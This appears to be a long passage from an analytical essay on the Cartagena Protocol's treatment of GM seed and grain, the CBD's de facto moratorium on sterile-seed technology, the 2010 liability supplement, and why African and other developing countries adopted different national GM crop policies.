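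The authority also has to base its decision on a risk assessment. It may require the company to carry out and pay for the assessment, so a ministry with two or three biosafety officials does not have to do that work itself. If the assessment leaves real gaps, for example on whether the inserted gene would spread into local maize varieties, Article 10.6 allows the authority to refuse the import.

The country can get something similar for the grain, but only if it makes a declaration in advance. Article 11.6 lets a developing country without a biosafety law declare, through the Clearing-House, that it will decide on a product before the first import. It must then carry out a risk assessment and decide within a predictable period of no more than 270 days. Article 11.8 gives it the same right as Article 10.6 to refuse under uncertainty. Paying for the assessment is harder, because Article 15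 lets an importing country charge the cost to the notifier, and a grain shipment doesn't have one. If the country never made the declaration, Article 11 gives officials no power to hold the ship, and they have to rely on their existing customs or food laws.

A failure to decide therefore has different effects on the two cargoes. If the importing country misses its 26 November deadline for deciding on the seed, the seed still may not enter. If the country made its declaration and then failed to decide on the grain, the grain counts as neither accepted nor refused under the treaty. An exporter would probably read that as permission to ship the grain and a cautious official as a reason to stop it, and Article 11 does not settle who is right.

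The seed arrives with documents that identify it as an LMO, name its traits, and declare that the shipment meets the Protocol's requirements. The grain's documents state only that it may contain LMOs and is not for planting. A farmer who buys the grain as feed can still plant it, even though Article 10 never applied to it.

The importing country may change its decision on the seed at any time in light of new scientific information, but must inform the company within 30 days and give its reasons. The company may ask for a review if circumstances change or new evidence appears, and the country must reply within 90 days. Advance informed agreement applies only to the first shipment. The approval must state how it applies to later shipments, and the country may require a new risk assessment for them.

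Now suppose that both cargoes come from the United States. Most of the Protocol's rules on trade, including the duty to notify, apply only to movements from one party to another. Parties must keep their trade with non-parties "consistent with the objective of this Protocol", but this does not bind the United States. In the Secretariat's collection, Dennis Stephens of the Canadian Grain Council told exporters outside the treaty that they would have to comply with the Protocol as each importing country had written it into its own law. This country has no such law. A country without a biosafety law therefore gets the least help from the Protocol when it buys from a non-party, which is when it would most need that help.

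### Strictness, coverage and effect

The Protocol is fairly demanding for seed and less so for grain. An exporter of seed has to ask the importing country and wait for its answer, and an overstretched ministry loses nothing by failing to reply. For grain, the Protocol mostly requires information. Pomerance claimed that the treaty requires a scientific risk assessment for every decision, which is true of seed but too broad for grain. A country can decide on grain under its own law, as long as that law is consistent with the Protocol's objective.

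The Protocol has more than 170 parties, including the European Union, but its coverage is much narrower when measured by exports. Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Paraguay are all parties and grow modified crops. Of the Miami Group, only Uruguay has joined. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but did not ratify, and Australia and the United States did not sign. Three of the five countries that plant the most modified crops, the United States, Argentina and Canada, are therefore outside the Protocol. The other two, Brazil and India, are developing countries and parties, so in trade between parties, developing countries now have exporters' duties as well as importers' rights, as Pomerance had predicted.

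The Protocol's effect is harder to judge, because consumers and national governments were changing the market at the same time. Farmers planted 58.1 million hectares of modified crops in 2002, up from 39.9 million in 1999, so adopting the treaty did not obviously slow planting, but it was not yet in force. The preparations that governments and traders made for it are better evidence. By the end of 2003, more than 100 developing countries were drafting national biosafety rules with money from the Global Environment Facility, the fund that serves the CBD. For grain, and for anything bought from a non-party, those national rules matter more than the Protocol's own procedure.

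Exporters outside the treaty were preparing as well. Canada had not ratified the Protocol, but its government drew up an action plan in 2003 to deal with industry's concerns about it. The country was then exporting about 2 billion Canadian dollars a year of commodities that included LMOs. The main grain exporters met twice in Argentina to agree on how to fill in the "may contain" paperwork. An international coalition of grain traders also proposed that a shipment sold as unmodified should need no such label if it was at least 95 per cent unmodified. The exporters were evidently trying to settle the details on their own terms before the parties did, which suggests that they expected importers to apply the treaty.

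### Victory or weakened text

When the Protocol was adopted, nearly everyone claimed success. The European Commission (2000) told EU governments that it had achieved "all its main objectives". Third World Network, speaking for most of the campaign groups in Montreal, congratulated delegates on putting the environment before trade, and pointed out that no earlier international instrument had recognised LMOs as a distinct category. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin described the Protocol as a clear victory for the CBD and a significant step towards putting precaution into practice.

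The case for calling the agreement a victory rests on Articles 10.6 and 11.8. In 1995 several industrialised countries had doubted that a protocol was needed. Five years later a binding treaty gave importers the right to refuse a product when the science was uncertain, and that right covered grain, which the exporters had fought hardest to protect. Pomerance thought the wording allowed several interpretations and believed that its drafters had tried to rule out decisions contrary to WTO obligations. But he conceded that others read the precautionary principle into it, and an importer needs only a defensible reading to refuse a shipment.

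The opposing argument is that the agreement's strongest rule covers only the smaller part of the trade in LMOs. Most of that trade was in commodities, and the agreement doesn't require exporters to ask permission before shipping those. The United States had argued all along that governments were already free to decide on imports under their own laws. If that is right, a clause confirming that they may refuse grain adds little beyond a better argument if an exporting country takes them to the WTO.

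The disagreement depends largely on which importing country one has in mind. The Protocol gave legal cover, for grain as much as for seed, to governments that had a biosafety law, trained staff and the will to refuse a shipment. Governments with none of these gained real protection only for seed, and only if it came from another party. Many of the countries that had asked for the treaty were in this second group in 2000, and the Protocol promised them help with training, money and risk assessment. Some of their delegates left Montreal doubting that promise because they had heard similar ones under the CBD.

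## The moratorium on sterile seeds and the dispute over liability, 2000 to 2018

### How sterile seed works

Under the Cartagena Protocol's import procedure, each country decides on one product at a time. Developing countries wanted a general halt on sterile seeds, and they got something close to one four months after the Protocol was agreed in Montreal.

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton-seed company, obtained a patent on a way to make a crop whose harvested seed will not germinate. Campaigners called it "terminator" technology. The CBD uses a broader term, genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs), for methods of switching a plant's genes on or off. Not all GURTs cause sterility. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency, in *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, gave the example of a crop that produces an insecticide only when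 a pest attacks it.

The patented method relies on three inserted genes. The first makes a toxin that kills the plant embryo late in the seed's development, but a stretch of blocking DNA keeps this gene inactive. The second makes an enzyme that cuts out the blocking DNA, and the third makes a repressor that keeps the second switched off. While the repressor works, the plants are fertile and the company can multiply its stock. Just before sale, the company soaks the seed in tetracycline, an antibiotic that disables the repressor. The enzyme then removes the blocking DNA. The farmer's crop still grows normally because the toxin acts only when the new seed is nearly mature, so the harvest can be eaten or spun but not replanted.

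Millions of farmers, particularly in developing countries, keep part of each harvest to sow the next year. With sterile seed they would have to buy new seed every season. Farmers who plant hybrid maize already do this because hybrids yield less when replanted, but in a bad year they can still sow grain they have saved. Critics also feared that sterility genes would spread to wild plants.

Supporters answered that companies would not invest in better seed if farmers could copy it freely. Manjit Misra, a seed scientist at Iowa State University, said in Leahy (2005), *Ban Endures on Terminator Seeds*, that developing countries failed to appreciate this. He also thought sterility could contain risky crops. In the American Midwest, experimental maize containing a protein for a pig vaccine had sprouted again in a field of soybeans, which sterile maize would not have done, and about 14 million kilograms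 of soybeans had to be discarded.

Third World Network, in *Renewed calls to ban 'Terminator Technology'*, replied that the inserted genes work only together, so the system would fail if they separated during reproduction. That is a serious weakness in a safety device, but sterility could still be used alongside other precautions. The containment argument was also strongest for drug-producing crops, whose seed poor farmers were not asking to save.

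### What the COP decided in 2000

The COP addressed sterile-seed technology in Nairobi in May 2000, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decision COP V/5*, a long decision on farm biodiversity. The operative wording is in paragraph 23. The COP used a text from the CBD's scientific advisory body, and GRAIN's *Sprouting up the CBD comes of age* described that text as hard-fought and relatively strong.

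Citing "the current absence of reliable data" and the precautionary approach, the COP recommended that products containing the technologies "should not be approved by Parties for field testing until appropriate scientific data can ...". Commercial use should wait until governments had carried out "appropriate, authorized and strictly controlled scientific assessments" in a transparent manner and the conditions for safe and beneficial use had been validated. The assessments should cover matters including ecological and socio-economic impacts and any adverse effects on biodiversity, food security and human health.

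This comes close to strong precaution, and the list of impacts is broader than any that importing countries secured in Montreal. In Nairobi the parties accepted socio-economic effects and food security as independent grounds for precaution, probably because a recommendation committed them to less than a treaty article would have.

The paragraph is a recommendation by the COP, addressed only to parties. It does not use the word "moratorium", and a party that approved a field trial would face no penalty. People call it a de facto moratorium because the technology would stay off the market for as long as parties followed it. *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), an article in the conservation journal Oryx, already described it as a call for a moratorium. Canada supported the text but insisted that it was "a recommendation and not an outright ban or moratorium".

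Campaigners at first agreed with Canada that the text did little. In June 2000 ETC Group (2000), a Canadian campaign organisation then known as RAFI, complained that a minority of Northern delegates had kept the COP from banning the technology. Five years later it was defending the same paragraph as a moratorium.

### The dispute over "case-by-case"

The COP reaffirmed paragraph 23 in 2002. An expert group then studied the effects of sterile seeds on small farmers and indigenous communities, and its critical report came before the scientific advisory body in Bangkok in February 2005. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected that the co-chairs had written the report without a final review by the group's members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 February 2005* (2005).

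During the meeting, ETC Group leaked Canada's negotiating instructions and accused Canada of trying to force through field testing and sales. The Tyee (2005), a Canadian news site, found the leaked wording milder. The wording asked governments to consider domestic rules for evaluating new varieties for field testing and commercial use. Stephen Yarrow of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency denied pushing for trials, but accepted that the language could lead to commercial use.

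African countries, Peru and the Philippines were among those that objected, according to ETC Group as reported in Leahy. Burkina Faso wanted the meeting to reaffirm paragraph 23 by number, but delegates settled on reaffirming the whole section on the technology. They could not agree on the expert report.

In January 2006, a CBD working group on indigenous and local communities met in Granada, Spain. Third World Network's *CBD's Terminator Technology moratorium reaffirmed, but weakened* reports that Australia dropped its demand to remove the precautionary approach from the preamble in return for wording under which further research would proceed by "case-by-case risk assessment". A footnote limited the phrase to variations within categories of the technology. Norway reluctantly agreed, and Uganda supported the footnote, even though the African Group, Egypt and the Philippines had all spoken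 strongly against sterile seed.

The phrase mattered because paragraph 23 treats sterile seed as a class. Under case-by-case assessment, a regulator could decide that it knew enough about one variety to approve a trial, even if little was known about the others. Canada thought this was already compatible with the 2000 text, since its regulators judged every modified plant case by case. A delegate from the Federation of German Scientists replied that most governments lacked biosafety rules that could handle such decisions.

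The COP met in Curitiba, Brazil, two months later. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded the debate of 23 March (Hajjar, Morgera and colleagues, 2006). Malaysia, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main coalition of developing countries, asked for the clause to be deleted, declaring that "paragraph 2(b) is not to be". Norway and Argentina supported Malaysia, though Argentina had sided with the exporters in 1999. New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland wanted to keep the clause.

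Indigenous representatives called case-by-case assessment a violation of their rights. The Ban Terminator Campaign, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that the dangers were too great to let each government decide on field tests. Small farmers demonstrated outside. But a pro-biotechnology research foundation warned that a ban would harm food production, and an industry representative pointed out that many of the technologies leave seed that farmers can save.

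The consensus rule helped the clause's opponents, because the 2000 recommendation would remain in place if delegates could not agree. On 24 March a small group dropped the clause and went back to the Bangkok text.

In section C of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 8 Decision VIII/23*, the COP "reaffirms" the section of decision V/5 on sterile-seed technology. It encourages further research on the impacts, but only "within the mandate of decision V/5 section III", and does not mention case-by-case assessment. It also encourages respect for farmers' rights to preserve traditionally cultivated seed, and urges parties to help developing countries make informed decisions about the technology. None of this made the halt more binding. Its supporters had prevented a weaker text but had not obtained a stronger one. Campaigners later cited this success when they asked for a halt to gene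 drives.

### Did the moratorium work?

No company has put sterile seed on sale. In a page archived in 2006, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency said it knew of no field trials anywhere in the world. ETC Group had referred to field trials in 2000, so the earlier record is less certain. The group also reported that by early 2006 Delta and Pine Land was testing sterile plants in greenhouses, which paragraph 23 did not forbid.

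The order of events weakens the case for crediting the COP. Monsanto, the American seed company, promised to hold the technology back in 1999, before the decision of May 2000. ETC Group itself said the public outcry of 1998 forced Monsanto to retreat and prompted the CBD to act. If so, the technology would have been absent from the market after the decision even if the decision had done nothing.

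National law is another explanation. India and Brazil told the Granada meeting that their laws prohibited seed sterilisation. Unlike the COP's recommendation, those laws bind companies directly, and they closed two of the largest farm markets in the developing world. India passed its law in 2001 and Brazil in 2005, so the COP may have influenced them, but their legislators may equally have responded to farmers at home. CGIAR, the international network of public crop-research centres, also refused to allow the technology in its centres, which closed off another route to poor farmers.

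Demand was probably weak as well. Farmers who saved seed had no reason to want a variety that prevented it. Where farmers already bought seed every year, companies could protect their varieties with patents, contracts and hybrids, without the bad publicity. Canada, which did not consider itself under a moratorium, had received no application to release such a plant. Sterile seed did not reach the market in the United States either, although the United States is not a party to the CBD and its agriculture department shared the patent. Something other than the COP's recommendation must have been enough to keep it off the American market, though American companies may also have worried about losing customers abroad.

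The best evidence that the recommendation mattered is how hard governments and companies fought over it. Governments spent three meetings on the text, and Syngenta and Monsanto lobbied throughout the Granada meeting, according to ETC Group, despite their public pledges not to develop the technology. But the governments may have been protecting a principle, since a halt on a whole class of modified plants, justified partly by social effects, could have become a precedent for other crops.

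The evidence therefore shows that companies had started to retreat before the COP acted, but it does not show whether they would have stayed away without the COP's decision. A company can easily withdraw a pledge quietly, and a text that governments had renewed in 2002 and 2006 made withdrawal more embarrassing. A refused application that cited paragraph 23, or a company document cancelling a trial because of it, would help to settle the matter, but neither side's account of the dispute mentions one. It seems likely that the moratorium had a modest reinforcing effect, but no company determined to sell sterile seeds ever tested it.

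### The liability talks

Developing countries were much less united over liability, where several now had exports to protect. The process promised in Article 27 of the Cartagena Protocol began in 2004 with a working group. The group held its fifth and last scheduled session in Cartagena in March 2008.

The central choice was between civil liability and an administrative approach. If imported modified maize crosses with a village's local varieties, farmers who lose income can sue the company responsible under civil liability. The government may care more about restoring the varieties. Under an administrative approach, it can order the "operator", the company or person in control of the maize, to repair the damage, or it can do the work itself and recover the cost from the operator.

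Importing countries wanted binding rules on civil liability because they believed only these would secure redress for the people harmed. They also had little experience with the administrative approach, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008* (2008). The African Group still insisted on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. It also wanted joint and several liability, which lets a claimant recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible, and it wanted states to be liable as a fallback to the operator. Ethiopia, Malaysia, Bangladesh, Cuba and Bolivia wanted defendants to have to prove that their organisms had not caused the damage.

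Other developing countries disagreed with much of this. The Philippines did not consider modified organisms inherently dangerous and, like Japan, supported liability only where someone was at fault. Mexico and Argentina wanted claimants to prove causation. China, Mexico and Ecuador joined the European Community and Japan in opposing any fallback liability for states. Brazil objected that requiring importers to show financial security could hinder trade between developing countries.

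The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributed the split partly to "hybrid" countries that both exported and imported modified organisms. Because their regional groups were divided, the Group of 77 and China could not bargain as a bloc the way they had in Curitiba. Sterile seed had not divided them because no developing country was selling it.

On the fourth day the two co-chairs, from Colombia and the Netherlands, proposed a package. The administrative approach could be legally binding, while civil liability would get only non-binding guidelines, with fault as the usual standard. It also included a supplementary compensation scheme and help with training. Developing countries led the rejection, and some delegates complained that the co-chairs had favoured exporters.

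Eighteen delegates then negotiated behind closed doors until 4:30 in the morning. They agreed that damage under the administrative approach would mean damage to biodiversity, taking risks to human health into account, but did not settle the standard of liability. Meanwhile, six large biotechnology companies offered a "compact", a contract under which they would pay compensation for damage. Some delegates suspected the companies had designed the compact's limits to suit themselves.

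### The Supplementary Protocol of 2010

The parties adopted the Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress in Nagoya, Japan, on 15 October 2010. It resembles the package that developing countries had rejected on the central choice. Under Article 5, each party must require operators to report damage, evaluate it and take measures in response. The government must identify the operator responsible, and may act itself and recover the cost. The damage must be significant, and measurable or otherwise observable.

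Article 12 is the only binding article on civil liability, which is a little more than the co-chairs had offered. It requires parties to aim for adequate domestic rules on material or personal damage associated with harm to biodiversity, but they may do this by continuing to apply their existing general law. It does not prescribe strict liability. A farmer who loses income therefore has whatever claim the national courts already allowed, unless the government passes something better. The treaty also leaves financial security to national law. The African Group and its allies obtained a binding treaty on liability, but not the binding civil liability they had mainly wanted.

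The Supplementary Protocol needed 40 ratifications and entered into force on 5 March 2018, more than 18 years after the promise in Article 27. By the mid-2020s it had a little over 50 parties, less than a third as many as the Cartagena Protocol. The European Union and many of its member states form the largest group. Japan, India, Mexico, Vietnam, Burkina Faso and Uganda have also joined, but most African states have not. Only parties to the Cartagena Protocol can join, which excludes the United States, Canada and Argentina.

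The treaty partly allows for those absences. A party must also apply its implementing law to damage from organisms that arrive from non-parties, and national law can define both the importer and the developer as operators. If modified maize from the United States damaged local varieties in Uganda, Ugandan officials could order an importer in Kampala to repair the harm. They would find it much harder to collect from the American company that developed the maize.

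## National bans and approvals since 2000, and why countries differed

The Cartagena Protocol left most decisions about grain to national law, and its 2010 supplement did the same for most damage claims. Governments that had negotiated the protocol together then adopted different national policies. By 2024 farmers in 26 developing countries were planting 57 per cent of the world's modified crops, according to *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) by ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes the technology. Most of that planting is in Brazil, Argentina and India. Very little is in Africa, whose delegates had argued hardest for precaution.

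### The African Model Law and Zambia's refusal of food aid

In July 2001 ministers of the Organisation of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, met in Lusaka, Zambia, and urged member states to base their legislation on an African Model Law on Safety in Biotechnology, which Egziabher had helped to draft. The model law restored much of what the African Group had lost in Montreal. It covered products such as flour and oil as well as living organisms, allowed refusal on socio-economic grounds, and made anyone who introduced a modified organism strictly liable for harm. Officials could approve an organism only on firm evidence that it posed no significant risk, a standard close to strong precaution.

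The model law was not binding, and few governments enacted it unchanged. Ethiopia's 2009 law came fairly close to it. Uganda's parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and a revised one, with strict liability, in 2018. President Yoweri Museveni sent both back, so although scientists could run field trials of modified bananas, Uganda had no law under which anyone could sell them to farmers.

In 2002 drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food. Much of the maize that the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, could offer came from the United States and contained genetically modified kernels. Zimbabwe, Mozambique and Malawi asked for the maize to be milled so that it could not be planted. Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, refused it in any form and called it poison. He sent Zambian scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States, and the government confirmed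 the refusal after they reported in October. The agency found other grain, and the mass starvation that some had predicted did not follow.

A government that accepts flour but not kernels is worried that farmers might plant the kernels, which could affect local varieties or later exports. Zambia refused the milled flour it was offered too, so those worries cannot fully explain its decision. It also had no biosafety law until 2007, and no regulator whose judgement the president could have relied on.

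### Kenya's ban and the courts

Unlike Zambia, Kenya already had a biosafety law and a regulator when it imposed its ban. It had passed a Biosafety Act in 2009, and by 2012 its National Biosafety Authority had four sets of regulations. On 8 November 2012 the cabinet banned the open cultivation of modified crops and imports of modified food until a review had assessed the long-term effects on human health. Two months earlier, a French team under Gilles-Éric Séralini had reported tumours in rats that ate modified maize, and the health minister cited the study. The journal retracted the study in 2013 because the team had used too few rats, of a strain prone to tumours, to support its conclusions. A Kenyan task force finished the review in 2014, but the government never published it and left the ban in place.

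Despite the ban, the government approved insect-resistant cotton at the end of 2019, and farmers planted it in 2020, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Africa's biotech acceptance grows as 3 more countries begin cultivating GM crops* (2020).

On 3 October 2022, during a severe drought, the cabinet of the new president, William Ruto, lifted the ban. At least four lawsuits followed. Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025), a Court of Appeal ruling, describes the litigation. In December 2022 the High Court suspended the cabinet's decision, adopting the precautionary principle until it had heard expert witnesses. In October 2023 the Environment and Land Court found the country's safety system adequate in a separate case brought by the Law Society of Kenya. It still required an environmental impact licence before anyone could grow or sell modified maize,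 according to Kenya Law's *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General* (2023). In November 2024 the High Court struck out the remaining petitions because it considered the matter already decided, which ended the suspension.

On 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal barred the government from taking any further step to allow modified crops and food into the country until the court had heard the appeal. The judges noted that nobody disputed how hard it is to withdraw a modified crop once farmers have adopted it, and they thought a delay of a couple of months was well worth it. More than a year later, *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026), a long article in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, described the block on imports but mentioned no judgment on the appeal.

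Meanwhile, Kenya's regulator approved an insect-resistant maize for cultivation in 2025, and activists challenged the approval in a separate case at the Kisumu High Court. An official told the court that the regulator was capable of regulating the crop, according to KBC's *NBA tells court it is fully capable of regulating GMOs in Kenya*. In July 2026 the regulator instructed customs and plant-health officers to let in modified plants, animals, microbes and veterinary vaccines only with its clearance, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

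The Cartagena Protocol lets a government invoke precaution against an exporter. In Kenya, farmers' groups and lawyers invoked precaution against their own government, and two courts accepted the argument. The judges also applied it more strongly than the treaty does, halting the crops until someone had examined the evidence.

### Burkina Faso's cotton

Burkina Faso at first embraced genetically modified cotton. In 2008 it introduced a variety with a Monsanto gene that protects the plant against bollworms, which can destroy up to 90 per cent of a crop. By 2014 more than 70 per cent of the country's cotton was modified, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Burkina Faso renews commitment to GM crops with Bt cowpea* (2020). A survey by Jeffrey Vitale and colleagues in the early seasons found a yield gain of about 18 per cent.

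But the fibres of the new varieties were shorter, and spinners pay less for short fibres. According to Africanews (2016), the cotton companies bore the loss, because they had to sell the lint abroad while farmers received a government-guaranteed price regardless of lint quality. The companies also supplied the seed, and in 2016 they went back to conventional varieties and began working out how much compensation to claim from Monsanto. Fears for health or the environment played little part in the decision.

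Burkina Faso's cotton harvest rose by 17 per cent in the first season without genetically modified seed, from 586,000 to 683,000 tonnes, according to a news report on the campaign site GMWatch. The rise is weak evidence about the seed, because harvests also depend on rain and the area planted. By 2018 the head of SOFITEX, which buys about 80 per cent of the country's cotton, expected talks with the German company Bayer about bringing the modified seed back (Gakpo 2018, *Burkina Faso cotton industry wants to bring back GMO seeds*).

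It is unclear whether the seed has returned. Agroportal, a Portuguese farming site, reposted an ISAAA report that Burkina Faso had approved new modified hybrids with longer fibres for 2024 to 2033. Sahel Intelligence's *Burkina Faso : La production cotonnière vise un bond de 69 % en 2026-2027* gives official figures for the 2025–26 harvest that list only conventional and organic cotton. "Conventional" can mean "not organic" in the cotton trade, so that category could include modified cotton, but the figures show no sign of a large return. In August 2025 the government suspended all activities of Target Malaria, a research project working towards gene drive mosquitoes.

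### Nigeria, South Africa and the current count

Nigeria started later and moved into food quickly. In 2019 it approved a cowpea that resists the pod borer, a caterpillar that ruins much of the crop. Cowpeas are beans that many West Africans eat daily. In 2024 Nigeria released TELA maize, which resists insects and tolerates drought better. Ethiopia's position has changed considerably since its delegate led the fight for a strict protocol. It relaxed its 2009 law in 2015, when it wanted cotton for a growing textile industry. In 2025 it approved its own TELA maize, its first modified food crop, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*, an overview on a plant scientists' website.

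South African farmers have grown genetically modified crops since the late 1990s and now plant 2.7 to 3 million hectares of them a year, mostly maize and soybeans. The government was already approving these crops when it negotiated the Cartagena Protocol alongside other African states. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a campaign group that usually opposes the government, wrote that the government had surprised critics by understanding the concerns of developing countries.

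South Africa applies the same rules to genome-edited plants as to other modified plants, and *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), a US Department of Agriculture report, calls those rules "highly stringent". In October 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal set aside the approval of a drought-tolerant maize because officials had not properly examined its risks. Yet unlike Kenya's cabinet in 2022, South Africa does not treat modified food as an emergency measure. In the drought year of 2024 it bought $105 million worth of American maize and soybeans, the most in 30 years.

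Eight African countries probably grow genetically modified crops commercially today. ISAAA AfriCenter's *Top 10 Facts About Agricultural Biotechnology and Biosafety* (2024) listed seven for 2023: Eswatini, Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Sudan. Ghana joined them with cowpea in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Other counts differ a little. ISAAA's global report, quoted in HumanProgress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*, dates both Ghana and Kenya to 2024, while AgbioInvestor's *Global GM Crop Area Review* (2024) has chapters on only five African growers.

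The number of African countries planting GM crops rose from three in 2018 to seven in 2023, but the area planted has not risen quickly. The seven countries planted just over 2.93 million hectares in 2023, about what South Africa can plant alone. According to Leny, Algeria, Madagascar and Zimbabwe still ban both the import and cultivation of GM crops.

### Fear of losing European customers

National temperament doesn't explain why some governments banned genetically modified crops that others approved, because policies have changed too fast. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2001), the American political scientist Robert Paarlberg rated the policies of Brazil, China, India and Kenya on a scale from promotional to preventive. On biosafety, he rated China permissive and the other three precautionary. By 2005 India had approved modified cotton, and Brazil had passed a law under which its farmers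 became the world's second-largest growers of modified crops.

Journalists and economists often point to trade. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that few African countries had followed South Africa, partly because European attitudes influenced African politicians and partly because they feared losing European buyers. Paarlberg made the argument most fully in his 2008 book *Starved for Science*. He pointed out that Africa sold about six times as much farm produce to Europe as to the United States, so European tastes mattered more than American ones.

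Trade studies suggest that governments had less to lose than they feared. Paarlberg himself examined export figures in a 2006 article and found that only a tiny part of Africa's sales to Europe was at risk. Europe mostly buys coffee, tea, cocoa, fruit and flowers from Africa, and companies sell no modified versions of most of these. Using a model of the world economy, Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson (2005) found that European import barriers would only slightly reduce sub-Saharan Africa's gains from modified crops. If African countries banned modified imports to keep their access to Europe, their consumers would lose far more than their exporters gained.

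The fear of losing exports did have some basis. Mauro Vigani, Valentina Raimondi and Alessandro Olper (2012) scored the rules on genetically modified organisms in about sixty countries and compared the scores with trade in farm goods. Countries traded less with each other when their rules differed more, especially on labelling, approval and traceability. But this loss affects only crops that a country sells to a stricter partner, so it should lead to caution about those crops rather than a general ban.

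Argentina's dependence on the European market influenced which modified crops it planted, but did not stop it from planting them. It exported large amounts of soybean products to Europe, yet it joined the Miami Group and was the second country to plant a modified crop commercially. For years it tended to approve only varieties that the European Union had already cleared for import, and a government office still assesses the commercial effects of each application.

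South Africa sells fruit and wine to Europe, and its modified maize puts neither at risk. Nigeria had no European cowpea market to protect, since the EU had suspended imports of its dried beans in 2015 because of pesticide residues. Concern about exports to Europe fits Zambia's case in 2002 moderately well, since its farmers were selling vegetables and organic produce there. It fits Kenya's ban badly, because the cabinet banned imports of food that Kenyans would eat themselves and cited health as the reason.

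### Weak regulators

Mariam Soumare, an analyst at the African Union's development programme, blamed "unworkable national legislation" and a lack of capacity to run a regulatory system, according to *Just four African countries grow GMO crops* in the South African magazine Farmer's Weekly. When the Protocol came into force in 2003, the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity similarly noted that only a few of the developing countries then drafting biosafety rules, among them China, Colombia and Uganda, had started to implement them.

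Weak regulatory capacity explains delays better than it explains bans. Without a law, nobody can apply for approval, so Uganda's farmers have gone without modified bananas even though no Ugandan government has banned them. Bans caused mainly by weak capacity should end once a regulator exists, but Kenya imposed its ban three years after passing its law. Peru banned the production and import of modified organisms for ten years in 2011, partly to build up its regulatory capacity, and in 2021 extended the moratorium to 2035. Sudan has grown modified cotton since 2012, though its regulators have no obvious advantage over Kenya's.

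### Crop diversity and saved seed

Peru's other reason was to protect its biodiversity. Importers had raised the same concern in the Protocol talks. In *Agricultural Genetic Engineering, International Law and Development* (2006), Philippe Cullet, a specialist in environmental law, applied it to Mexico, where farmers first bred maize. Inserted genes had already entered some traditional varieties there, and removing them is probably impossible. Mexico's record fits his argument well, since it has allowed commercial planting of modified cotton but in 2025 wrote a ban on planting modified maize into its constitution.

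Other cases fit less well. India has kept a moratorium on a genetically modified brinjal (aubergine) since 2010, even though its scientific committee had approved the crop. Neighbouring Bangladesh, which also has many local varieties, grows it commercially. Cowpea comes from Africa and has wild relatives in West Africa, yet Nigeria and Ghana chose it as their first modified food crop. Maize came to Kenya from the Americas, so cross-breeding there threatens farmers' varieties but no wild ancestors.

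Many Kenyan opponents are more concerned about who controls the seed. Under a 2012 law, a farmer who shared uncertified seed through a community seed bank risked two years in prison and a fine of a million shillings, about 7,700 dollars, according to Castanet's *Kenyan court declares law banning seed sharing unconstitutional*. Fifteen smallholders challenged the law, and in November 2025 the High Court struck down those parts of it. Although the case was not about genetic modification itself, the groups that oppose modified maize welcomed the judgment as part of the same struggle, because they expect patented seed to bring similar restrictions.

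### Foreign companies, donors and campaigners

African negotiators distrusted the companies early. In 1998 Monsanto ran advertisements in Europe presenting biotechnology as an answer to hunger. All the African delegates except South Africa's at seed talks at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization jointly protested this use of their countries' poor. They called the technology "neither safe, environmentally friendly, nor economically beneficial to us". Ann Maina, who coordinates the Kenyan group that supported the 2025 injunction, has described the fight over seeds as "a battle against corporate control".

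Crops from public institutes have had a somewhat easier passage, as one would expect if distrust of companies matters. Bangladesh's brinjal came from the public sector. A state research institute developed Ghana's cowpea, and Nigeria's came from a similar programme, with seed that farmers can save. But distrust gives way when a crop is profitable. Indian farmers plant modified cotton, introduced through a venture with Monsanto, on more than 95 per cent of their cotton land.

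Paarlberg put more weight on European governments and campaign groups. In his account, European donors gave more aid than the United States, helped African ministries draft European-style laws, and funded groups that spread fear of modified food. Educated Africans with ties to Europe then adopted European attitudes, although Africa's farmers had much more to gain from the technology than Europe's.

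Surveys partly support him, because ordinary consumers were less hostile than their governments. Simon Kimenju and Hugo De Groote interviewed 604 shoppers in Nairobi in late 2003. Only 38 per cent had heard of modified crops, but 68 per cent said they would buy modified maize meal at the price of their usual brand. Enoch Kikulwe, Justus Wesseler and José Falck-Zepeda found a similar willingness to buy modified bananas among 421 Ugandan households in 2007. These answers are weak evidence of settled opinion, since most respondents had never encountered the product, but they make it unlikely that popular pressure alone produced the restrictions.

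Foreign money also supported modified crops. Monsanto and the Kenya Agricultural Research Institute began breeding a modified sweet potato together in the mid-1990s, the first big partnership of its kind. *Bridging the gap* (Dowd-Uribe 2023) describes how supporters then founded ISAAA and the African Agricultural Technology Fund to arrange more partnerships. Anyone who attributes Kenya's decisions to outside influence would need to explain why European influence prevailed in the cabinet in 2012 and lost in 2022.

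Falkner and Aarti Gupta (2009) tested the idea of outside pressure by asking whether Mexico, China and South Africa were converging on the American or the European model of regulation. They found that none had simply converged on either, and that each used parts of both according to its own priorities. These are large countries with more freedom to set their own policy than Zambia or Malawi, so the finding does not settle how much outside pressure shaped policy in states that depend heavily on aid.

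The negotiations are harder for Paarlberg to explain. African campaigners received European money and ideas, but African governments asked for things that European governments opposed. African delegates wanted stricter liability than the EU did, and some of Egziabher's arguments, such as the danger of microbes escaping in a hot climate, had no European counterpart.

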